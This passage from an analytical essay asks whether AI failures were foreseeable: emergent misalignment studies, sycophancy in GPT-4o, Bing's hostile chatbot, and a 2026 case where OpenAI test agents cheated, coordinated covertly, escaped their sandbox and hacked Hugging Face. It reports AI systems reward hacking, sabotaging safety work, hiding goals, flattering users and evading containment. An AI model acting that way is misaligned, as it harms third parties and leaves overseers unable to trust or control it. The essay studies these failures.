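or about one in 125. The sample is tiny, people who care about a subject are likelier to answer questions about it, and a catastrophe might come long after the machines. Even if the figure is a hundred times too high, it is still more than 20 times the three in a million at which Arthur Compton was supposedly ready to stop the atomic bomb. Leading researchers held views like these while the field spent very little on the problem.

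Some builders acted on the warning by founding companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in an interview the following year. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he helped launch OpenAI. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, again giving safety as the reason. They argued that somebody would build these systems anyway, so careful people should be among the first. Robert Fano, who ran a large computer project at MIT, had made a similar argument in 1964, when he told U.S. News that stopping computer technology would be like trying to keep a river from flowing to the sea, and that the sensible course was to build dams.

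Geoffrey Hinton wishes he had thought sooner about the danger, but he had already considered it by 2015. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London that year, he told a reporter from The New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He did not expect machines more intelligent than people before 2070. When Bostrom asked why he continued the research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in May 2023, he said that he no longer believed the danger was so distant.

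Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, followed a similar path. In endorsing *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he described machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend", which was also Wiener's worry. Yet he turned his own research towards safety only in 2023, after ChatGPT, when he cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI to between 5 and 20 years. He has written that he took so long because accepting the risk means questioning the value of one's own work. Moody-Adams would recognise this as a motive for affected ignorance, but Bengio knew the argument and did not let it bother him.

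On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

By 2026 the builders were arguing about how likely the danger is and what to do about it. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the claim that having goals inevitably leads to power-seeking, because he finds the argument too vague to support that conclusion. He still considers power-seeking a serious risk, because developers find it hard to predict or control what training produces. The same month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. LeCun, who has left Meta to start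 his own company, still regards language models as a dead end and the fear of a takeover as misplaced. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February, and its contributors still disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

### A researcher of 1956

In the summer of 1956 a small group met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. The organisers had predicted that ten people working together for two months would make a significant advance. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses that forecast and Omohundro's argument to examine how far such predictions can be trusted.

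A Dartmouth participant could not have called the danger of machines taking control unthinkable. Turing had raised it on the radio, and Wiener had written a popular book about the risks of automation in 1950. The organisers had even put self-improvement on their agenda, which was one step short of what Good told IBM in 1958. A participant who expected rapid success had more reason to take that step than a colleague who thought the project hopeless, but Burck's article shows that the optimists tended not to take it. In 1957 Herbert Simon forecast a computer chess champion within ten years, and Marvin Minsky thought that computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty, but the public's worries hardly appear in the forecasts that Burck reports.

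Even so, it is hard to say what the participant should have done. He might have reached Good's argument in an afternoon's thought, but nobody could have turned it into a precaution for machines that had just learned to prove simple theorems. If we blame him at all, it should be for a lack of curiosity, though Fricker's word, "disappointment", fits better than blame. He has a full excuse for missing the more specific danger that a program with a harmless goal will resist being switched off, because nobody had yet described it.

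### A researcher of 2012

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a large descendant of Rosenblatt's Perceptron. Their success started the boom that led to today's systems.

The 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard university textbook, discusses whether the success of AI might mean the end of the human race, and it mentions Omohundro's chess program. A researcher who had read the whole book would probably have come across the idea. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for missing any of the first four versions of the danger, from Butler's to Omohundro's.

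A network that labels photographs cannot resist human control, so its makers were entitled to get on with their work without searching for such risks, much as an engineer who designs a garden shed needn't study earthquakes. The duty to search fell on the institutions that directed the field, namely the professional association, which already had its panel's advice, and the companies that began hiring neural-network researchers by the dozen. *Concrete Problems* depends on little that was discovered after 2012, and Randløv and Alstrøm had reported their simulated cyclist riding in circles fourteen years before that. A modest programme of research would probably have produced most of the paper earlier. So if we describe the risk as harm from machine learning as people practised it, the institutions were mildly at fault for not looking, and most individuals were not.

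Many people had considered the risk and put off dealing with it because they thought it was distant. Their estimate turned out badly, but Fischhoff's experiments with students showed why that alone doesn't make it unreasonable. A better criticism is one they could have understood at the time. Experts disagreed by decades about when such machines would come, and earlier forecasts had a poor record. Given that evidence, someone whose best guess was 2070 should still have thought 2030 likely enough to justify starting some work immediately.

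### A researcher of 2023

After the extinction statement, no one who built advanced AI could claim that the question of extinction had never come up. Each builder's culpability therefore depends on what it did about this known but uncertain risk.

Even Zimmerman would blame a builder who kept going despite judging that he ought to stop, but most of those who signed the warning and kept building did not judge that. They thought that staying in the race made a good outcome more likely. Anyone who relies on this reason should be able to show that it holds, for instance that the presence of careful companies makes the others more careful and does not merely add competitors. A builder who rejected the warning owed a reply to the arguments as they then stood. Repeating Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in would have been much less excusable in 2023 than in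 1960, because by 2023 nobody could say in detail what had gone into the machine.

The statement names a result, extinction, and doesn't explain how it would come about. Every later failure of an AI system was foreseeable in 2023, and had been since 1960, if it is described only as "a machine does something its makers did not want", but none was if the description includes the model, the task and the peculiar thing that went wrong. The test that separates the Edinburgh lamps from the Chesterfield ampoules helps here too. Wiener's warning gave builders reason to take certain precautions whatever form the failure took, such as checking what a system had really learned, limiting what it could do unsupervised, and keeping the means to stop it in time. If those precautions would have prevented the harm, a builder in 2023 who left them out can't be excused because nobody had imagined that particular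 failure.

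## Emergent misalignment: whether surprising failures of language models were foreseeable

In February 2025, less than two years after the extinction statement, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues reported that a language model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways that its makers and users do not want, and AI researchers call a behaviour emergent if it appears in large models but not in small ones. Nobody seems to have described this failure beforehand, though a few earlier warnings came close.

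### One bad habit

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), the version of their study published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every reply consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no warning to the user. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everybody on the computer alter the copy.

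After this training the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. The researchers also asked it eight everyday questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to relieve boredom, and were surprised that about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The trained model's answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and advice to a user fed up with their husband to consider a hitman.

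The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked themselves, with another copy of GPT-4o scoring each answer for harm and coherence. One referee noted in the journal's *Peer Review File* that on questions fixed in advance the rate fell to about 3 per cent or less in every model then tested except GPT-4o. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out more generally that any single rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. These points don't cast doubt on the effect itself, because the original model gave no harmful answers to the same eight questions.

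In the study's controls, models trained on secure code stayed harmless. Models trained on the same insecure code also mostly stayed harmless if the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. A third set of models, trained to comply with harmful requests (known as jailbreaking), did as users asked but did not start giving harmful replies unprompted. Betley and colleagues infer that the models generalized from the apparent intention behind the replies, because the code was identical in the class and in the original experiment.

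They then tried training data with no code in it. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue thousands of number sequences, and removed the instruction from the resulting data. The numbers 666 and 911 came up often in these sequences. A model trained on them also gave harmful answers, mostly when the question was formatted like the training examples. Training on numbers generated without the instruction had almost no such effect.

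The effect was stronger in more capable models. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about half the time, and GPT-4o-mini hardly ever. Evans thinks weaker models may not understand why it is wrong to slip a flaw into a naive user's program. The effect also appeared in a model that had never had safety training, so undoing that training can't fully explain it. Other teams soon produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 per cent for models trained on these three kinds of advice, across 168 questions on other subjects.

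### What researchers expected

Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post that collects early reactions, they had trained the insecure model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it rated itself poorly, so they tested whether the rating was accurate.

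Before publishing, they gave researchers who did not know the outcome a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans reported that the researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. His summary did not include the number of people who answered or their ratings. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called the exercise "a little survey" and said he knew of no earlier theory that predicted the result.

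A small survey without figures is weak evidence about how many researchers were surprised, but the design was good because people who do not know which outcome occurred cannot be influenced by hindsight. The list also made the task easier for them, because someone else had already thought of the possibility. Fischhoff's shortened diagram of reasons why a car might not start suggests that thinking of the possibility is the harder part.

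After the result became public, many people said it was obvious. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, had predicted that tampering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but he said the result still surprised him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, said he would not have predicted it. He thought it was possibly good news, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked.

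*Nature*'s referees disagreed too. One found it very surprising that a model trained to write insecure code would express hatred of humanity. Another thought earlier work readily explained it. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity, so a narrow set of examples might switch off refusal everywhere. Betley's team replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Their jailbroken models support this reply, because they had lost the habit of refusing and still did not behave like the models trained on insecure code. The same referee also suggested goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns something that fits its training examples but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. That description fits the result, but it also fits almost any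 case in which training goes wrong.

### Explained or predicted?

OpenAI researchers offered an explanation within four months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) split the model's internal activity into patterns that people can label, including one the researchers called a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened this pattern. Amplifying it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it restored a misaligned one. A little further training on harmless examples also reversed the misalignment.

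This leaves open why a model would take on a whole bad character when a narrow bad habit would fit the examples just as well. Evans's answer is that a model has learned from an enormous amount of text about people and fictional characters. Many of them are malicious in general, but hardly any are honest and kind about everything except Python code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) summarized the same idea in the title of a talk, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the bad characters by matching the relevant patterns against a million web documents, and they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

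In November 2025, Anthropic published a more realistic version of the experiment. As Evans describes it, the company gave a Claude model its usual training on programming tasks, but let it get full marks on some of them by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers let it work on a real software project for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Its written reasoning sometimes included plans to hide its goals from the user. Cheating on tests is a common problem in AI training, so a developer could run into this version of the problem without choosing to train on bad examples.

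All these explanations came after the result, and a good explanation can make a surprise look inevitable. They don't show that the result was foreseeable unless a researcher with the knowledge of January 2025 could have used them to predict it. Some of the ingredients were available by then, since the training text contained villains and several writers had already described chatbots as characters that a model plays. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the relevant internal pattern before fine-tuning had made any model misaligned, which is evidence that the cause was already in place. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. But both teams did this work already knowing that fine-tuning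 could cause emergent misalignment.

A better test is to forecast outcomes nobody has seen. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote more than 5,000 questions asking whether fine-tuning a particular model on particular data would make it noticeably more deceptive or more prone to flattery. On a set where the right answer was yes exactly half the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 48.8 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Fable 5 in 51 per cent, about the same as random guessing. Both models came out long after the original result and had presumably been trained on text discussing it.

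Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that reached 69.7 per cent. One model reads the training data and scores how consistently the data pushes towards misbehaviour, and a statistical formula combines that score with how often each failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs. They measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which only approximate how a model acts in open conversation. The forecaster is clearly better than chance, but it relies on a record of past runs that nobody had when Betley's team began.

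Forecasts also improved quickly after the effect was announced. Within days, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave an 85 per cent chance that it would appear in models without safety training, and a pseudonymous researcher called Janus expected it to be stronger in stronger models. Both predictions were correct. The effect had been an unknown unknown until February 2025, but people predicted its variations reasonably well once they knew to ask about them.

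But new results kept surprising even the people who knew most about the subject. Evans's team trained a model to answer with bird names that had fallen out of use since the nineteenth century, and found by accident that it behaved as if it were living in that century. When asked about a recent invention, it mentioned the electric telegraph. In another experiment, training a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography but never named him made it identify as Hitler.

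### Bing, flattery and owls

Other failures of language models have surprised their makers or the researchers who found them, and the surprise was not always as well founded.

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to selected users. Within days it had threatened a student who published its hidden instructions. In a conversation of about two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the system, and limited sessions to five questions. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. This is doubtful, because a tester could have found the problem by holding a longer conversation. A user had also complained about the chatbot's rudeness on Microsoft's support forum in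 November 2022, and in 2016 the company had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, within a day of its release because it was posting racist messages.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 failed in a milder way, but far more people were using it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT. The new version flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been holding flattery in check. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or flattery, "for a while", and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company's researchers were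 studying related problems, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new version "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the scores were good and users in a small trial liked it. But a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had found that people tend to like flattery, so the trial would have gone well whether the model was better or just more flattering.

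Subliminal learning is a stranger case. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Evans and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them, that model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, although the numbers contained no reference to owls. This worked reliably only if the two models had started as the same network. They also proved that, when two networks share a starting point, a small enough training step on the first network's output cannot move the second further from the first, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect in language models comes from LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that uses less computation. If so, the danger is narrower than it first appeared, but it would have been no easier to foresee.

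| Failure | Earliest published statement of the question | Did the developer test for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostile chatbot, February 2023 | Microsoft's own Tay showed the danger in 2016. Ethan Perez and colleagues described harms that build up over a conversation in February 2022 | Microsoft tested for harmful content, but apparently not enough in long conversations |
| Emergent misalignment, February 2025 | None for the exact result. Cleo Nardo's essay on the "Waluigi effect" (2023) and Carson Denison and colleagues (June 2024) came nearest | OpenAI screened customers' training data, but its filter passed the insecure code |
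| Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025 | Ajeya Cotra described models that merely seek approval in 2021. Perez and colleagues measured flattery in December 2022 | No test before release |
| Subliminal learning, July 2025 | None for the exact result. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2015) came nearest | No product had failed. The experiment was apparently the first test |

Nardo had argued that training a chatbot to be good makes it easier to bring out its exact opposite, and called this the Waluigi effect, after a Nintendo villain. Denison and colleagues, at Anthropic, had rewarded models for minor cheating, such as flattering a user's politics, and found that these models occasionally rewrote the code that computed their own reward. Hinton's experiment is the closest parallel to the owls. He trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a larger one, and left out every example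 of a 3. The small network still recognised most 3s, because the larger network's outputs for other digits contained some information about what a 3 looks like.

### New failures or old ones?

A defender of the developers can point out that the nearest precedents seem close only in hindsight. A reader of Denison's paper in 2024 had reason to worry that cheating leads to worse cheating, but no reason to expect that training a model on insecure Python code would lead it to praise Hitler. Fraser's prediction was correct, but an engineer could not have used it to decide what to test. Betley and colleagues say in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. It would be odd to blame a company for missing what the whole field missed, including researchers whose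 work is to imagine how AI might go wrong.

Critics of the developers can answer that this demands too exact a forecast. Researchers had known since Wiener that a machine may learn something other than what its makers meant to teach it, and in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety even when users do not intend it to. *Position* (2026), a sceptical paper that calls for stronger evidence, adds to the critics' case. It reports that training on odd but harmless tastes produced "misaligned" answers 5 to 6 per cent of the time, or slightly less. Others had measured about 4 per cent after training on malicious code. If almost any unusual training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, then the earlier, general warning about fine-tuning was the right one.

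Both sides describe the failure at the level of detail that suits them, as the lawyers did over the Edinburgh lamps. The more useful matter is what the general warning required. After Qi's paper, anyone who altered a model had reason to check how it behaved outside the task they had altered it for. That check would have been easy. If a fifth of the answers to ordinary questions are harmful, the chance of seeing at least one in ten answers is

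1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Even if only 3 per cent of answers showed the problem, a hundred answers would reveal it about 95 times in 100. This treats the answers as independent, though some questions brought out far more harm than others. A tester who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have found the problem this way, much as Nadia would have found the gas by analysing the air in a hot van.

The same check would miss misalignment that was better hidden. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, and those models gave harmful answers only when the trigger was present. Evans describes a model trained mostly on normal recipes, plus a few fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. It suggested freelancing when someone asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the question was about making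 money quickly in the maritime industry. No reasonable tester would have thought to ask about that industry, so a developer who did the ordinary checks and missed this would have a good excuse.

On this test OpenAI has little excuse over the flattery. The question had been raised in print and in the company's own rules, its researchers could have written a test, and its staff noticed something wrong in time. Its failure was closer to TEPCO's handling of the tsunami estimate than to Graham's failure to imagine an invisible crack, though the consequences were much smaller and OpenAI corrected its mistake within days. Microsoft is in a similar position over Bing. It may not have been able to foresee a declaration of love, but it knew that chatbots turn nasty and that people like to chat at length.

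The case for blaming anyone for failing to foresee emergent misalignment or subliminal learning before 2025 is weak. The people who found these effects were already looking for problems, and nobody outside a laboratory is known to have been harmed by either. A company that sold fine-tuning to the public could fairly have been expected to check the fine-tuned models' answers on ordinary subjects, but failing to do so would have been a small fault.

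Evans says that in 2026 Anthropic discovered some misalignment in models built for internal testing. The company had trained them to answer every request, however dangerous, so that it could measure what an unrestricted model can do. It had not meant to give them bad dispositions of their own, and it did not release them, but its staff were using them to develop the next generation of models. If Anthropic trained them after November 2025, it could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the possibility, because its own researchers had already published the experiment on cheating.

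## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: unprecedented or foreseeable

Emergent misalignment doesn't seem to have harmed anyone outside a laboratory, but in July 2026 misbehaving models did harm a company other than their developer. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, though nobody had told them to.

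On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident". On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and claimed that the attack "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

An event can be both unprecedented and foreseeable. The Trinity test was unprecedented, but the people who ran it had spent years predicting it. OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected such intrusions to become more common. Novelty therefore excuses the company only if it kept the staff from foreseeing the attack, which depends on what they had already seen.

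### What OpenAI's staff saw

Most of the public evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. A company that expects lawsuits has good reason to write such a report carefully, so the passages that count against OpenAI are probably the most reliable.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
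| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board. The test went on | The responders and on-call staff |
| 5 July | The shared service had broken down, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. They began repairs | The leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board |
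| 7 July | The tests resumed | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 17 July | The day after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe | Nobody had yet made the connection |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved | The security team |

The team made its observation more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alarm came two weeks before it. OpenAI concedes in the report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company's own summary used "should have" instead of "could have". The difference matters under the capacity standard, because someone who could have noticed a danger is to blame only if she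 also should have noticed it.

The appeal to hindsight is partly fair. Security teams deal with many alarms, and a test of hacking ability will set some off. Anyone who reads the log now knows which entries matter, and Fischhoff's experiments show how hard it is to set that knowledge aside. But on 27 June the responders had worked out on their own that agents were passing messages through a service meant for something else. They didn't have to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to see that the agents were doing what the test was supposed to prevent.

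### A decade of cheating

The agents were looking for the answers to their test. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from the company's own work a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

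Later examples came much closer to the events of July. In September 2024 OpenAI published a safety report on a model called o1. In one hacking exercise, a fault had kept the intended target from starting, so the model could not do the exercise as intended. It found a mistake in the setup of the computer running the test and used it to get the answer. OpenAI judged this harmless, but wrote that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and had used them in an unexpected way. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks.

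Impossible tasks mattered in 2026 too. The hacking test contained 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198, about 22 per cent of the test, made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On these figures an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare and unexpected combination of events. The combination may have been rare, but the company knew about most of the contributing factors. The test's designers had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI had let the agents work on them for far longer than its products normally allow.

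The agents' coordination does seem to have been new. OpenAI says that this is the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation, and that it learned only afterwards that agents had sometimes improvised ways to communicate during training. A planner in 2025 could have predicted that a model would try to cheat on a hard test, but it would have taken more imagination to predict that agents working on separate tasks would find one another and divide the labour. By late May, however, a team had seen agents exchanging messages, so predicting this no longer depended on imagination.

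### Unimagined, misread or never passed on

OpenAI cannot plausibly say that it never thought of agents escaping. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and lists unauthorised outside connections among the risks its controls were meant to prevent. An escape was a known unknown for OpenAI, as a flood was for TEPCO.

OpenAI's misreading of the warning signs explains more of what happened. OpenAI writes that when it repaired the shared service in July, it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA's engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights. Each time they found a reason to class it as acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called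 this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen easily during a hacking test, because an alarm seems explained once someone has traced it to the test.

It is harder to say whether the responders deserve blame for this. The judges in *Roe* could compare Graham with hundreds of other anaesthetists, but hardly anyone had experience of interpreting the behaviour of hacking agents. It is fairer to blame the rule they worked under, which apparently let a test continue unless somebody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI has since reversed this for its most serious alerts, and now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Writing the new rule required no knowledge of Hugging Face or message boards, so OpenAI could have adopted it before the tests began.

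The leaders who handled the breakdown on 5 July also did not know about the message board, although one team had seen agents using it in May and responders had identified it eight days earlier. If they had known, they would have had reason to doubt that repairing one weakness was enough, since any agent that found another could tell the other agents. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed.

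### Does a company know what its staff know?

Philosophers designed their accounts of blame for a single person, such as Alessandra, who either had the dog in mind or didn't. At OpenAI, one group knew about the messages and another decided whether to resume the tests. It isn't obvious that the company knew something if neither group knew all of it.

American judges have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals to the government as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, and others knew the other parts, the bank knew them all. The appeal court approved, partly because companies divide knowledge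 among their employees and could otherwise plead ignorance whenever no single employee knew everything.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Captains in the fleet had asked for a warning light, but managers had dismissed the idea. In 1990 an English judge stopped the ferry company's manslaughter trial because the prosecution could not prove that any one senior person was guilty and was not allowed to combine the faults of several people. Parliament changed the law in 2007, and British courts now consider how a company's senior managers organised its work.

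The 2007 approach is better than adding up what different employees know. If one employee knows that agents are exchanging messages and another knows that the tests are about to resume, it does not follow that anyone has thought the agents will get out again. Together, these facts resemble what Bob knew when he parked in the buses' spot. The company had the information to draw the conclusion, which helps to show that it had the capacity to notice the danger, but not that it was aware of it.

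This raises a difficulty for the capacity standard. If OpenAI had no reliable way of passing a research team's observation to the security leaders, perhaps the company was unable to notice, and inability normally excuses. People have this excuse because they don't design their own memories, but a company's managers decide who reports to whom, who may stop a test and what the monitoring covers. OpenAI had a system that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but used it mainly on its staff's programming agents rather than on research tests.

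Tracing works better for organisations than for individuals, because decisions about staffing and monitoring often leave a dated record, while it is hard to find the moment when Alessandra should have set an alarm. Zimmerman would still look for a manager who knew that the arrangement was wrong, while Nelkin and Rickless would need only one who knew that it carried a risk.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a further reason to blame the organisation itself in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). If we could blame only individuals, he argues, people could arrange their affairs so that a group did harm for which nobody was fully answerable. But blaming an institution can let its leaders off, as critics said of the 9/11 Commission's verdict. An inquiry into OpenAI can avoid this by naming the decisions about monitoring and about resuming the tests, and who made them.

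### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, filed the first suit over the attack on 29 September. The suit alleged that OpenAI had failed to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants a court order to prevent a repeat and that OpenAI says the suit has no merit. State officials were already investigating, with Alabama issuing a subpoena in August and California serving one in late September.

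California's suit of 16 November, the latest, accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes, make the company give up any profits from the practices in question (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack, and had itself been warning about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years. It also says that the company withheld details of the other incidents. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed report and commissioned an independent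 one.

California objects in particular to OpenAI removing protections from its models while testing them. OpenAI had a sound reason to remove them, because a test with the protections on cannot show what a model could do without them. But a company that removes these protections has to rely on the sandbox instead, so it should give the sandbox much more attention.

"Entirely foreseeable" is an exaggeration if it covers the cooperation between agents and the choice of victim, but it fairly describes the kind of harm, in which an agent leaves its test and uses other people's computers to cheat. The test that separated the Edinburgh lamps from the Chesterfield ampoules also favours California. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running and drastically cut the research agents' access to outside networks. Had it done so on 27 June, in response to what its staff already knew, the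 agents could hardly have reached Hugging Face two weeks later, though some research would have been delayed.

### "Every major AI lab"

According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. This may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it is hard to reconcile with "unprecedented" as a defence, because the more labs recognise a problem, the harder it is to call it unforeseeable. However, Pusateri was speaking in November, and some of that recognition came only after the attack.

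The reply could also mean that OpenAI took as much care as its competitors did. An American appeal court considered that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank a barge from each tow. The government broadcast weather reports by radio twice a day, and a crew that heard them would have taken shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners pointed out that most tug companies didn't supply one.

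Judge Learned Hand still held them liable. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He held that courts must have the last word, because some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. He did not strictly need to go that far, since he also found that there was no settled custom, as some tugs had receivers and others didn't.

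Letting judges override custom risks hindsight bias. Rachlinski recommends custom as a standard because people set it before the accident, whereas a judge who overrides it already knows which precaution would have helped. The risk is smaller when the precaution was already in use somewhere, as radio was. It is also smaller when the "custom" belongs to a handful of competing companies, because their practice is much weaker evidence of what care requires than the habits of a whole medical profession.

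OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the radio was its system for reading models' reasoning, which it already used elsewhere. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its detection methods. But the agents often stated their intentions openly in their reasoning, so a cruder version might well have caught them. Under Hand's principle, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that no other laboratory monitored its research tests this way.

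### The other laboratories

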